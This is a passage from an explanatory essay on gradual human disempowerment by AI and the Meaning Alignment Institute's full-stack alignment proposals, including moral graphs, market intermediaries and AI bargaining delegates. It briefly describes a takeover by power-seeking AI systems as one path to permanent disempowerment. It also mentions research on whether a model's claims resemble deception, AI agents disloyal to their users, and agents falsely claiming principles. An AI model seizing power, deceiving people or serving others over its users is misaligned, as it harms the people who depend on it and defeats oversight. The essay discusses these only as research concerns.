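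### Indicators, simulations and AI that works with people

Of the projects Douglas was making no effort to pursue, developing indicators was the one he most wished he could do himself. He imagined a set of measures, with forecasts for each and some allowance for important things that are hard to count. One difficulty is that officials who aim at a number can often improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. Another is that governments, an obvious audience for the indicators, might come to benefit from people having less influence. Douglas thinks rules that keep people involved are doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term, so he wanted indicators that regulators could use to judge which rules are worth having. By August 2025, Deger Turan and others were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

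Simulations with hundreds of AI agents were already possible. Douglas was most interested in how ideas spread through such a population, which ideas survive, and whether groups of AIs can escape a bad arrangement that no single member can leave alone. A finished project might be an experiment on one of these questions or software that makes such experiments easy for others to run.

The list also included basic research on what kind of agent a language model is. When a reader asked for specific experiments, Douglas suggested studying the game of twenty questions, in which a model says it has picked a secret object when nothing inside it has fixed the answer. Researchers could examine what happens in the network at that moment to see whether it resembles deception. He also suggested repeatedly retraining a model on conversations with users who hold fixed beliefs about it, to see whether those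 beliefs change the character of later models. He knew of no demonstration that this happens.

Douglas was working on AI tools that help people govern, such as arbitrators whose neutrality anyone can prove, or ways to disclose one fact while keeping others private. He also wanted developers to build AI that works with people instead of aiming mainly to replace them. One practical step would be a benchmark that scores a person and an AI working together, so that companies have a number to improve. But tests with people are expensive, and it is easier to train a model to appear to have done the job than to train it to ask a question at the right moment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that such work would help much.

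### Seven plans and a fellowship project

To get people started, Douglas promised to comment on the first ten plans he received, each of less than a page. He had received seven when he last edited the post. That is a modest response, since a plan needed only an evening's work and he said he would answer even scrappy ones, but it shows that a few people wanted to do more than discuss the problem. It is unclear whether any of the seven plans became a thesis or a paper.

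The best-documented project from these months came out of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) summarised an early draft of a paper and asked for feedback. The mentors, Duvenaud, Douglas, David Krueger and Jan Kulveit, had all co-written the original argument, so the project is better evidence that they were training people than that outsiders had taken up the list.

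GideonF asked whether people could permanently lose all meaningful influence over civilisation even if they could still switch every AI off. The draft groups the ways this might happen by where they start. Some start with the people in charge of the AIs, who could concentrate power in their own hands or choose to give it to the machines. Others start with the AIs' goals or their effects on people, and include a takeover by power-seeking systems, laws that lock in the AIs' position, and a culture made by AI that gradually changes what people value.

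The remaining paths involve the wider system and are the closest to the original argument. If a country's hospitals, power grid and payments all depended on AI, using even a working off switch would kill thousands of people. Officials could keep a human veto over each important decision, but a rival without one would act faster. All countries could agree to slow down together, but that would require better coordination than they have ever achieved.

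A list of paths can show that an off switch is not enough protection, but it does not show how likely each path is. GideonF also considered how the paths interact, which brings the project close to Douglas's request for an account of several AI risks at once.

By the following spring, interest had spread beyond the authors' circle. Jason Collins, who wrote *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026), came to the subject through a course on AGI strategy run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. He had previously argued for handing more decisions to AI, because research since the 1950s had found that statistical predictions often beat expert judgement. He still thinks people should capture those benefits, but sees a tension with where handing over decisions might lead. Readers like him are important to the original paper because they know from their own field what good reasons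 people have for giving up decisions.

### "I can do a better job"

In the August 2025 interview, Wiblin said the ideas felt like a beta version. He thought researchers first had to debate how strong each supposed effect is, drop the weak ones, and settle on perhaps half a dozen scenarios that a decent number of people find plausible. Duvenaud agreed completely. He described himself as a computer scientist and "an amateur in all these things", and said he had come on the programme partly to give an analysis so amateurish that sociologists, historians and economists would feel baited into saying they could do better.

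He was harsher about economists whose models always make machines good complements to human labour and who treat anything further as unimaginable. He acknowledged that some economists take the possibility seriously, but said the rest were not doing their job. Wiblin added that even a 5% chance of machines replacing people in everything would justify having some researchers look more than ten years ahead.

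Wiblin also suggested that specialists might stay away because nobody fully understands why present institutions work, let alone future ones. Duvenaud had the same worry. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, he was trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. Researchers could measure the probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940 and adjust their method until its forecasts improve. They would then use the same method with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. The 1940 headlines would provide a test against real events, which long-range forecasts usually lack. But states and firms needed people as much in 1940 as in 1930, so a method that passes this test could still fail to predict what happens when they need people less, which is the change the disempowerment argument is about.

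## Full-stack alignment and its way of representing values

Douglas's list divided the disempowerment problem into projects that people could take up separately. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small nonprofit, and a network of academics proposed a single programme based on a different diagnosis. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that no longer need people to neglect them, whereas the institute's researchers think institutions already neglect much of what people care about because they record it badly. They expect AI to make this worse.

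The institute announced the programme in July 2025, in *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, on behalf of more than 30 researchers. They included Duvenaud, several speakers from the workshops, and Joe Edelman, who had earlier proposed "time well spent" as a measure for online services. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. The programme aims to do both at once because, according to the research plan of the Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a misaligned institution puts pressure on everything above and below it, so a well-behaved AI inside it would not remain well-behaved for long.

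### How a wish for connection becomes quarterly revenue

Suppose a woman opens a social media app because she wants to feel closer to her friends. The recommender system can't observe that wish, so it records what she clicks and how long she stays. The company counts her as a daily active user, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Nobody can tell from the revenue whether she arranged to meet a friend or scrolled alone until one in the morning.

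Edelman and colleagues call this chain of people, systems, companies and markets a stack, and argue that each level passes on less of what people wanted than it received. They acknowledge that real institutions are not arranged so neatly. The institute's announcement gives similar examples from education and medicine, where a pupil's love of learning becomes a test score and a patient's hope of feeling well becomes a list of billable procedures.

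They blame three things for the loss. First, incentives at one level distort what happens at another, as when advertisers pay for attention, so the platform pursues it. Second, shared goals become hard to express. Once politicians judge schools by test scores, parents compare schools the same way, and the public debate is about how to raise scores. Parents who wanted their children to become creative adults have no obvious place to say so. Third, laws and elections take years to correct a mistake, while the technology changes in weeks.

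A better record of what people value would help those parents make their case, but it is less clear that the record would lead an advertiser to pay for friendship instead of attention.

### The case against preferences

Economists usually represent what somebody wants as a ranking. If a person prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, any utility function *u* with *u*(*A*) > *u*(*B*) > *u*(*C*) represents that ranking. AI developers use the same idea when they ask people which of two replies is better and train a chatbot to produce the kind that people choose. Edelman and colleagues call a model of value "preferentist" if its ranking only has to satisfy mathematical conditions and omits the reasons behind it.

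Two people may both choose another hour of videos over going to bed, though one loves the videos and the other is miserable and wishes he could stop. Because their rankings of the two options are identical, any system that uses only those rankings must treat them the same way.

Economists have proposed repairs for this problem. Some leave out choices made under the influence of addiction. Others try to work out ideal preferences, which IEAI (2026), a research institute in Munich, describes as what people would want if they were rational and informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or as being informed, and the ranking cannot settle either question. They add that researchers need some idea of a value before they can ask about it. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, researchers have to know that keeping a promise under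 pressure is a relevant test.

Rankings also leave out the reasons people give when they disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want limits because some speech threatens people's safety. Each group can respond to the other's reasons, and someone may change their mind. A system that stores only the two groups' rankings records their disagreement as a difference in taste. It would also record the rejection of slavery as a change in preferences, with nothing to mark it as moral progress.

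A defender of preferences could respond by describing the options in more detail, so that "watching because I love it" and "watching because I can't stop" are ranked separately. Edelman and colleagues accept that this might work in principle but say it would need an impractically large number of options. If ten yes-or-no facts about a person's reasons matter, each option has 1,024 versions, and 20 options produce about 210 million pairs to compare. Their objection is therefore largely practical, and it is weaker against a system that can guess most of those comparisons from a few.

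The position they criticise is widely held. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Ahmed and colleagues built on an earlier critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan, a lead author on the full-stack paper, so they were looking for this problem, but the count still shows how common it is.

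### The case against plain text

Language models seem to avoid this problem because people can write down what they care about. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Edelman and colleagues call any approach values-as-text if it relies on written statements without an account of what a value is or how values relate to each other.

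The main example is a chatbot instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would do a bit of both. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which response to give, so the model relies on patterns in its training data and may respond differently next time. If something goes wrong, the developers can add "but be safe", but they cannot predict how the new phrase will interact with the old one, and the model might stop giving any medical advice.

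Written statements also capture things that are not values. People asked about their values often answer with political slogans, which gives influence over the AI to whoever is best at spreading slogans. In a long conversation, the AI may suggest a goal that the user accepts out of politeness, and the goal will look like the user's own in the transcript.

Law consists of text too, but Edelman and colleagues exempt it because courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting it. In episode 325 of The Jim Rutt Show, recorded in autumn 2025, Edelman said he has no objection to writing values down. He thinks people need a theory of values to know how much they have to write, and he complained that Claude's constitution used words such as "harmless" without defining them. Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026 with a much longer one that gives reasons for its principles, which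 answers part of his complaint.

### What makes a model thick

Edelman and colleagues want a representation of values that meets three requirements. It should resist distortion, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for friendship, or a manipulated change of heart for one the person would endorse after reflection. It should handle shared values and norms, such as trust within a community. It should also generalise, so that an AI or a regulator facing a new situation can work out what people's existing values imply and trace the decision back to those values.

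They call a representation that does this a thick model of value, and compare it to a grammar. English grammar rules out some strings of words but doesn't determine what people say. A thick model would likewise rule out some things as values while leaving people to choose among the rest. They also compare it to type systems in programming, which stop a program from treating a name as a number. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, an outside survey of alignment research, groups the programme with work that traces many classic alignment problems to "a type error about human values".

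There are four ways to make a model thick:

- **Restrict what a value can be about.** A model might accept only things that people consider part of living well. Being a good friend would qualify, but getting rich would not if the person wants money only for what it buys.
- **Tie values and norms to real practices.** A rule would count as a norm only if a community actually accepts it or uses it to cooperate. This excludes fashions, as well as principles too vague for anybody to follow.
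- **Test their fitness.** The philosopher David Velleman suggests that values are considerations that stay useful across many people and situations, as honesty does. For norms, the test might be whether people could justify them to one another.
- **Require each change to be an improvement.** A new value has to correct a mistake in the old one or show how to balance two that conflict. Somebody torn between honesty and tact, for instance, might come to value respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when each matters.

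Edelman and colleagues expect most models to combine these tests, which can give conflicting results. If a village shuns divorced women, the shunning is a norm by the test of practice, but it fails the test of justification because the women could reasonably reject it. Anyone building a thick model must decide which test takes priority, which affects what the model can include.

### A moral graph, step by step

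The most developed thick model of value predates the full-stack programme. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe moral graph elicitation, a method they tried on 500 Americans in 2023. The method restricts what a value can be about and uses people's judgements of improvement to decide which values should guide an AI.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of considerations that people tend to use together when making choices and that reflect what they cherish. Somebody choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a long talk. Only the quiet counts towards a value, because it reflects what this person cherishes in a friendship, while being open is just necessary for having dinner there.

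One of the trial's questions came from an imagined ChatGPT user, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Participants first wrote what they thought the answer should take into account. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant to find out why they had responded that way. It could ask about similar choices they had made, a person they admired, or the good that a rule was meant to protect. By contrast, a preference survey might have asked whether the chatbot should recommend an abortion, and a collection of written statements might have produced "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

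One participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When asked for a personal story, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare at college and said they would have had an abortion because they were thinking mainly of themselves. They said they now try to consider other people's feelings and the full consequences, and turn to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 summarised this on a values card called "Religious Adherence", which listed what ChatGPT should attend to, such as actions that fit the user's beliefs and the consequences of not following them.

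The software compared each new card with existing ones and merged those that seemed to express the same value. Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who had switched from acting on one value to acting on another. In one story for the abortion case, the person went from helping someone confused follow her intuition to helping her engage with her confusion. Participants were asked whether the person in the story had become wiser, rather than which value they preferred.

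If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising somebody in distress. The values and arrows together form the moral graph. To find the winning value in each context, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A value's score is

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

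where *N* is the number of values, the sum covers every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of arrows that leave *u*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85.

Suppose two values have arrows to *A*, *A* has an arrow to *D*, and two other values have arrows to *F*. If a value with no incoming arrows scores 1, then *A* and *F* each score 2.7 and *D* scores about 3.3. *D* outscores *F* despite having fewer incoming arrows, because people judged *D* wiser than *A*, which was itself judged wiser than two other values. The method assumes that these judgements carry over from one comparison to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over a single step and called for more research.

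### What the trial showed

The participants were representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose between the abortion question, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one about the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) wrote that they had to discard only 2 of 71 possible arrows because people disagreed about which value was wiser.

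About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first response sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. The researchers ran two comparison groups of 300 people on Polis, a platform where users vote on one another's statements, and moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant question. But only participants in the main trial had a personal conversation about their lives, so they may have been rating the experience of being listened to.

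The researchers also report that 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. An appendix seems to describe the same result, but says that participants endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept the outcome as fair without thinking the winning value is wiser. The full-stack paper presents the result as 89% agreeing that both the process and its output were fair.

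GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. One way to measure it would be to write an equally persuasive story for the reverse of each change and count how many people approve of both.

The evidence that the graph brings out expertise is thin, because it comes from one value in one scenario. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of those interviews, or about 13. As the researchers had hoped, it rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while falling slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

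None of these results concern how an AI behaves, and the researchers did not train a model on the graph. They did publish a sample conversation in which GPT-4 picked suitable cards before replying to one of the researchers, who played a parent whose child won't take Ritalin. Edelman and Klingefjord cautioned that participants had judged only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had consequences that some people disliked.

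The next step was supposed to supply that evidence. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train an open model on data from a larger graph and have crowd workers assess it within four to six months. His final report on the grant contains no results. The full-stack paper, published two years after the trial, still uses the trial as its case study and describes its own approach as "still mostly theoretical" with "few existing implementations". In *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, one sympathetic forum reader found the elicitation method interesting for helping groups agree but doubted how much it would do for AI alignment, a judgement that fits the evidence so far.

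### Assistants that look after a person's values

Edelman and colleagues propose five applications. Three concern negotiation, markets and democratic regulation, and the other two concern how a single AI system should behave.

A value-stewardship agent would help its user work out what matters to them and then act on it. It should prevent value collapse, in which people replace the many things they care about with one that is easy to measure. An assistant told that its user wants to be healthy might start optimising blood test results. A stewardship agent would ask what the user wants from health, and might learn that it is the joy of moving around.

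Edelman gave a longer example on The Jim Rutt Show. By default, an agent that rents out somebody's holiday home would look for the highest price. A stewardship agent would first ask the owner which past guests had felt right and which decisions had been hard. The owner might have loved renting to an old couple who appreciated the house. The agent would look for similar signs in new applicants, accept or refuse the clear cases, and either refer the hard ones to the owner or decide them and check with the owner afterwards. Its picture of the owner's values should improve with each hard case.

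Jim Rutt, the host, pointed out that applicants' agents would lie to get the house. Edelman agreed that such a system needs reputations and ways to verify claims, but said many others were already working on those, so his group concentrates on deals that benefit both sides. Rutt added that landlords probably could not legally write down some of the criteria they use, which may be a harder problem than lying. An owner who sincerely cares about the character of the neighbourhood may in practice be turning away families or foreigners, and an agent that faithfully represents the owner's values would do the same unless it also took account of what the law allows.

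### Agents that understand norms

The other application, normatively competent agents, deals with rules of this kind. Human workers follow many unwritten rules, and they usually know when a written rule doesn't fit. An AI moderator with a list of banned slurs might ban members of a minority who use one of them with pride among themselves. An agent collecting data might use so much of a small website's bandwidth that nobody else can use the site, even though no written rule forbids this.

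Zhi-Xuan has worked on how a machine could learn unwritten norms by watching people. The method estimates what each person is trying to achieve and then looks for behaviour that those goals do not explain. Suppose a self-driving car watches an empty junction at night. A driver who only wanted to get home would stop 2% of the time, say, while a driver following a rule to stop would do so 90% of the time. If the car starts with a 1% probability that the rule exists, seeing one driver stop raises it to about 31%, and seeing a second raises it to about 95%.

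An agent does not learn when to make exceptions to a norm just by learning the norm, so Edelman and colleagues would add contractualist reasoning, in which the agent asks what rules the people affected would agree to. The agent could also ask what would happen if everybody did the same. For example, a thousand agents copying an entire website at once would take the site down, even though one agent doing so does little harm.

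The paper leaves open how to turn ordinary written policies into a form that supports such reasoning. The disempowerment argument raises another difficulty. The car can learn human norms from other drivers because those drivers are people. If most of the vehicles, workers and moderators that an agent observes are AI systems, it will learn their norms instead, and these could drift away from anything people would have agreed to.

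### Who decides what counts as a value?

A grammar that excludes some things as values gives power to whoever writes it. When Rutt asked Edelman how he avoids building his own values into it, Edelman proposed testing whether the grammar can express a wide range of values that people already recognise, but not things that plainly aren't values, such as a random phrase about purple flamingos. This test would catch a grammar that cannot express honesty. It is less useful for disputed cases, because somebody first has to decide whether they count as values.

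Abortion is such a case. On Rutt's programme, Edelman said that people don't mind if others have different tastes, but want everyone to follow a norm, and are glad to learn a wiser value. By this test, "abortion is murder" expresses a norm. The participant who wrote it was making a claim about a third party, the unborn child, rather than describing a personal approach to hard decisions. The interview was designed to find a value, so it turned the claim into something more personal. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's own faith and conscience. Someone who believes a life is at stake could fairly object that this leaves out the main point.

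The same participant also refused to let the card apply to everybody, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. The participant then accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". This agreement was narrower than the project's stated aim of one model, tuned on values with broad support, that would work for people of every ideology and culture.

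Edelman and Klingefjord could reply that their method has a modest task. They reported that Republicans and Democrats agreed on what a chatbot should consider while still disagreeing about abortion. That agreement may be enough for a chatbot answering a frightened girl who asks about abortion, but it would not be enough for a legislature, which has to choose the rule.

*AI models inherently alter human values*, a LessWrong essay, argues more generally that any restatement of people's values, by a person or a machine, also reshapes them. In the trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. A critic could say it had changed their thinking, and the survey could not distinguish the two. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish moral growth from manipulation by asking whether a change corrects an error that the person can recognise, but they list how to do this reliably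 as an open question.

### Whether models already know this

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human moral argument, so they may not need anyone to spell out how honesty relates to tact. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues considered whether a developer could tell a model to be wise and rely on what it had absorbed about wisdom. They wrote, "This could work!", but objected that nobody would know what values the model was using or be able to make sure that they were the best available values rather than the average of its training data.

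Some research supports their caution. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes the values that models express as only superficially coherent, and reports that alignment training makes them more uniform. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) finds that models rank values differently at the first and fifth steps of a dilemma that grows more complex. But this isn't necessarily a fault, since a sensible person might put honesty above loyalty when a friend has told a small lie, and reverse the order when the truth would get the friend killed. Moral graphs are meant to capture this dependence on context. Both papers also date from May 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

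Even if a model had excellent moral judgement, outsiders would still want to check why it gave a particular answer. A graph lets them see which card the model used, who proposed the value and who judged it wiser, but it can't show that the model really followed the card. The cards are written in ordinary language, with phrases such as "signs of genuine curiosity in the user", which a language model has to interpret. Edelman and colleagues criticise plain text because nobody can prove how a system will apply it, but the same is true of a values card. The card adds detail and a record of where it came from. A long constitution that gives its reasons can provide much of the detail, so the record may be the more lasting advantage.

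### Institutions with no reason to listen

Rutt's strongest challenge used the example of breakfast cereal. Manufacturers once sold cereal as a health food. Then one found that adding sugar made children pester their mothers for it, and the others had to follow. An executive whose pay depends on the share price in the next few quarters has an incentive to add the sugar, regardless of what the company knows about what parents want for their children.

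Edelman replied that such races to the bottom come from a misreading. The market records that parents bought the cereal, but not that they regret their children's cavities, so a loss is counted as a success. He proposes replacing the market with a mechanism that responds to what both customers and shareholders care about as human beings. This would remove the executive's incentive, but the executive is among those who would have to give up the old arrangement. The company may also be well aware of the regret, since it could find out through a cheap survey.

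The Meaning Alignment Institute wants to reform AI, markets and governments together because it accepts that better AI is not enough. It wrote in a planning document that markets would push against wise AI systems and that geopolitics would favour ruthless ones. Edelman told Rutt that his group looks for places that would gain from adopting one of its ideas early, and he agreed that small communities could try them before the rest of society. If the ideas succeed, organisations that bargain for thousands of people might become very powerful. Edelman said the group had perhaps seven to ten safeguards in mind and did not know whether they would work.

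A better record of values can help an institution, such as a good school, that wants to serve people but doesn't know how. But the company that replaced its clerks with AI could know exactly what they value and still have no reason to act on it. Edelman and colleagues recognise that companies and states may stop needing people, and suggest paying companies according to how well their customers' lives go. That would give companies a reason to care about their customers, but the clerks would benefit only while they had money to spend.

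## Proposals for redesigning markets, negotiation and democratic institutions

A better record of what people value changes little unless payments or decisions depend on it. In June 2025, Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman proposed a way to tie payments to it in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, which describes an AI agent that buys on behalf of many people at once and pays each seller according to how much its customers benefited.

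### Paying garages for cars that run

The main example is car repair, where most drivers cannot judge the work. An intermediary would have five components. An assessor finds out what each driver wants, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks new, and later checks whether the car still runs. A bundler groups drivers with similar cars and finds garages that specialise in them. A contract builder sets a minimum and maximum price, with the final amount depending on the result. A central mechanism assigns groups of drivers to garages according to the garages' bids and past performance. The last component lends money to garages or insures them, because they may wait months for their final payment.

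Suppose a garage normally charges $400 for a repair, and the intermediary offers $250 if the car breaks down within six months and $500 if it doesn't. A garage whose repairs last with probability *q* expects to receive 250 + 250*q* dollars, so the offer beats its usual price only if *q* is above 0.6. Careful garages will accept the offer and careless ones won't, even if drivers can't tell them apart.

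The assessor's mistakes reduce the reward for care. Under this contract, a garage with a 90% success rate expects $100 more per repair than one with a 50% rate. If the assessor reports the wrong result one time in five, the difference falls to $60. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on contracts for AI agents, evaluating the agents' results is generally noisy and costly, and the evaluator is often an AI too.

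Contracts of this kind already exist where results are easy to measure. Some airlines pay for maintenance based on whether the aircraft can fly, and some health insurers pay doctors based on their patients' health. Klingefjord and Edelman expect AI to extend such contracts to results that can only be measured by asking people. Grouping customers also matters, because a large company has no reason to negotiate separate terms with a customer worth $20. On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman imagined 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. Together they would offer Anthropic more than the usual price if they made progress and less if they didn't, and Anthropic could treat them like any other large business customer.

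One reader of the proposal pointed out that a gym can't control whether its members turn up or how they live the rest of the time. A gym that earned money from its members' vitality might also prefer to admit people who are already fit. To prevent this, the assessor would have to estimate how each member would have fared without the gym, which is much harder than checking whether a car runs.

Klingefjord and Edelman prefer intermediaries to regulation and redistribution, which they think concentrate power in governments and a few large companies. To keep the intermediaries in check, they propose making them audited nonprofits and having several compete in each market.

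Paying by results does not in itself favour ordinary people. *Teaming Up with AI* describes 2026 guidance from Amazon that recommends paying by results as a way for organisations to replace some human workflows with AI without a large upfront investment. For example, a firm that pays only for finished accounts takes less risk when it replaces its clerks with AI.

### Whether anyone ran the experiment

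The Meaning Alignment Institute's *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, an application for $185,000 in funding, proposed starting with groups of 12 to 20 people before a full test with 200. In the full test, an AI would learn what was missing from the participants' lives, suggest activities and spend $20,000 on their behalf, or $100 per person. The researchers would compare the results with the participants' ordinary spending and publish a paper. Klingefjord later wrote that the project had its funding and was well under way.

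By June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute had scheduled the 200-person test for that summer and narrowed it to people's social lives. The AI would match participants with outings and events, pay the organisers, and check repeatedly how things were going. In August, however, the institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an app that suggests small activities to a pair of friends. The app still lacked the contracts, the main feature of an intermediary, which the institute planned to add once the app worked well. The list of top posts on the institute's blog in April 2026 included no report of the test. The test seems not to have happened on schedule, and the institute does not appear to have published any results.

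Even a successful test could have shown only whether an AI can spend $100 on somebody's friendships better than that person can. The $20,000 stood in for wealth that AI might one day create, so the test would not have shown where the money comes from. The institute also warned in its application that 200 participants would not include the people who try to cheat such a system once it is large enough to be worth cheating.

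### Searching for better deals

The institute also wants AI to find agreements that people would miss. Edelman described a project called the super negotiator with Jakob Foerster, who studies systems of many AI agents at Oxford, and said they planned to hold a workshop on it there in November 2025. An AI would interview everyone with a stake in a dispute, including parties that negotiators usually leave out, such as a company's suppliers or the neighbours of a country at war. It would ask what each party would gain or lose from different outcomes and what it would concede, then look for terms they would all prefer to the current situation.

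Edelman thinks people also search too little when they make ordinary contracts. A personnel manager finds somebody to fill a vacancy, but nobody checks whether that person would be more useful elsewhere in the company. Rutt, who has negotiated many complicated contracts, agreed that most people stop looking too early.

According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Walmart already uses an automated platform to negotiate contracts with more suppliers than human negotiators could handle individually. But the platform belongs to Walmart, whereas a super negotiator is supposed to serve all parties. Somebody would have to pay for the super negotiator, and the parties would have to trust it with information they hide from each other.

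The project assumes that many disputes continue because nobody has found a good deal. Others continue because neither side trusts the other to keep its word. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI negotiators could commit to values and norms, such as dealing honestly, as well as to particular actions. A commitment to values or norms would cover events that a contract does not foresee. The researchers have not yet worked out how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. A thorough search for deals may not help people whose cooperation nobody needs, because the others can reach an agreement without them.

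### A bargain with a factory

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes giving every person an AI delegate. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy.

Suppose a factory gains 100 from a dirty process that costs each of ten residents 12. The residents lose 120 in total, so stopping it would produce a net gain of 20. If the factory has a legal right to pollute, the residents can pay it to stop. But if finding one another, agreeing on an offer and hiring a lawyer costs them 5 each, each can offer at most 7. Their combined 70 is less than the factory's 100, so the pollution continues. If AI delegates reduce the cost to 0.5 each, the residents can offer up to 115. They might pay 10.5 each, which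 would leave every resident 1 better off and the factory 5 better off.

Krier imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents forming such a coalition almost instantly. Delegates could also make much smaller deals. A lorry's agent might pay a fee to enter a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route if that is cheaper. A woman in labour would pass for free. He suggests that governments provide vouchers so that poor people can have delegates too.

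Even when people can communicate easily, a homeowner might demand an absurd price to allow a new building nearby. Krier proposes that homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept into software that makes the developer one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same price, he argues that exaggerating can prevent the deal but can't increase anyone's payment. But the homeowner with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating. If three homeowners would accept 5, 8 and 10, the common price has to be at least 10, and the third can raise it by claiming to need 12.

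Other designs face this difficulty too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Better AI could help if it made valuations easier to verify, but faster negotiation alone would not. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, so an owner who says a house is worth $10 million would pay tax on that amount. This would discourage bluffing but also penalise owners who really do value their homes that highly.

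The delegates also have to be loyal to their users. Krier expects users to abandon any provider whose agents serve somebody else. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, emphasises that much depends on whether agents operate within one platform or across several. Users will find it harder to leave a disloyal agent if their bank or online shop allows no other. Imas has tested whether language-model agents can barter with one another, but such experiments can't show whether anybody would honour the deals.

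### What bargaining cannot protect

The outcome of the factory example depends on who holds which rights. If the residents had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them 120 for a process worth only 100, so it would stop. If the factory has the right to pollute and the residents have lost their jobs, their delegates may be unable to help, because delegates can remove the cost of bargaining but can't give residents money to bargain with. The pollution harms the residents as much as before, but if each can now spend only 4, they can offer just 40 and the factory keeps running.

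Krier recognises that people's starting positions affect what they will accept. A poor farmer, for example, might accept pollution for little money because he needs cash. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic institutions change them. He would decide some community matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money. The state would enforce contracts and prevent dangers that nobody can sensibly put a price on, such as the release of an engineered pathogen.

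This leaves the question of who makes the state respect people's rights. Krier discusses a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power in the future because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier answers that public prices would make theft and bribery more conspicuous, and automated audits would make corruption easier to catch. But exposure restrains officials only if they have something to lose from it, and a government funded by AI profits might survive the publicity.

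### Representatives that can keep up

Democratic institutions may be too slow to defend the rights that bargaining requires. Edelman and colleagues imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond. They propose AI representatives that could act in time. Researchers would collect the constituents' values in a structured form such as a moral graph. A representative trained to apply those values to new situations would then negotiate limits on the project with the company's AI. It would give reasons that people could check against the values they expressed.

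A simpler system would use people's past preferences to predict how they would vote. Edelman and colleagues object that this system is accountable to no one and assumes that people's views don't change. However, they don't yet know how the representatives they propose could remain legitimate while acting too quickly for people to supervise. The moral graph trial did not test a representative of this kind.

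Another solution would be to slow the decision down. A law that delays every large permit by ninety days, for example, would give residents time to object without an AI representative. Edelman and colleagues expect countries that keep to human speed to forgo many of AI's advantages and struggle to compete. That is a strong reason to want fast representatives in areas such as finance or defence, but a weaker one for dams or railways, which take years to build anyway.

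Aviv Ovadya, who spoke in Vancouver, works on democratic capabilities, the practical means by which a large group can inform itself, deliberate and reach a decision that people accept. Societies can build and test these means before an emergency. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland brought together 99 randomly selected citizens to discuss abortion and other subjects. They recommended changing the constitution on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In 2022, Meta had about 6,000 people in 32 countries deliberate about bullying in virtual reality, but kept the final decision for itself. AI could make both kinds of meeting much larger and cheaper, but it would not make their recommendations binding.

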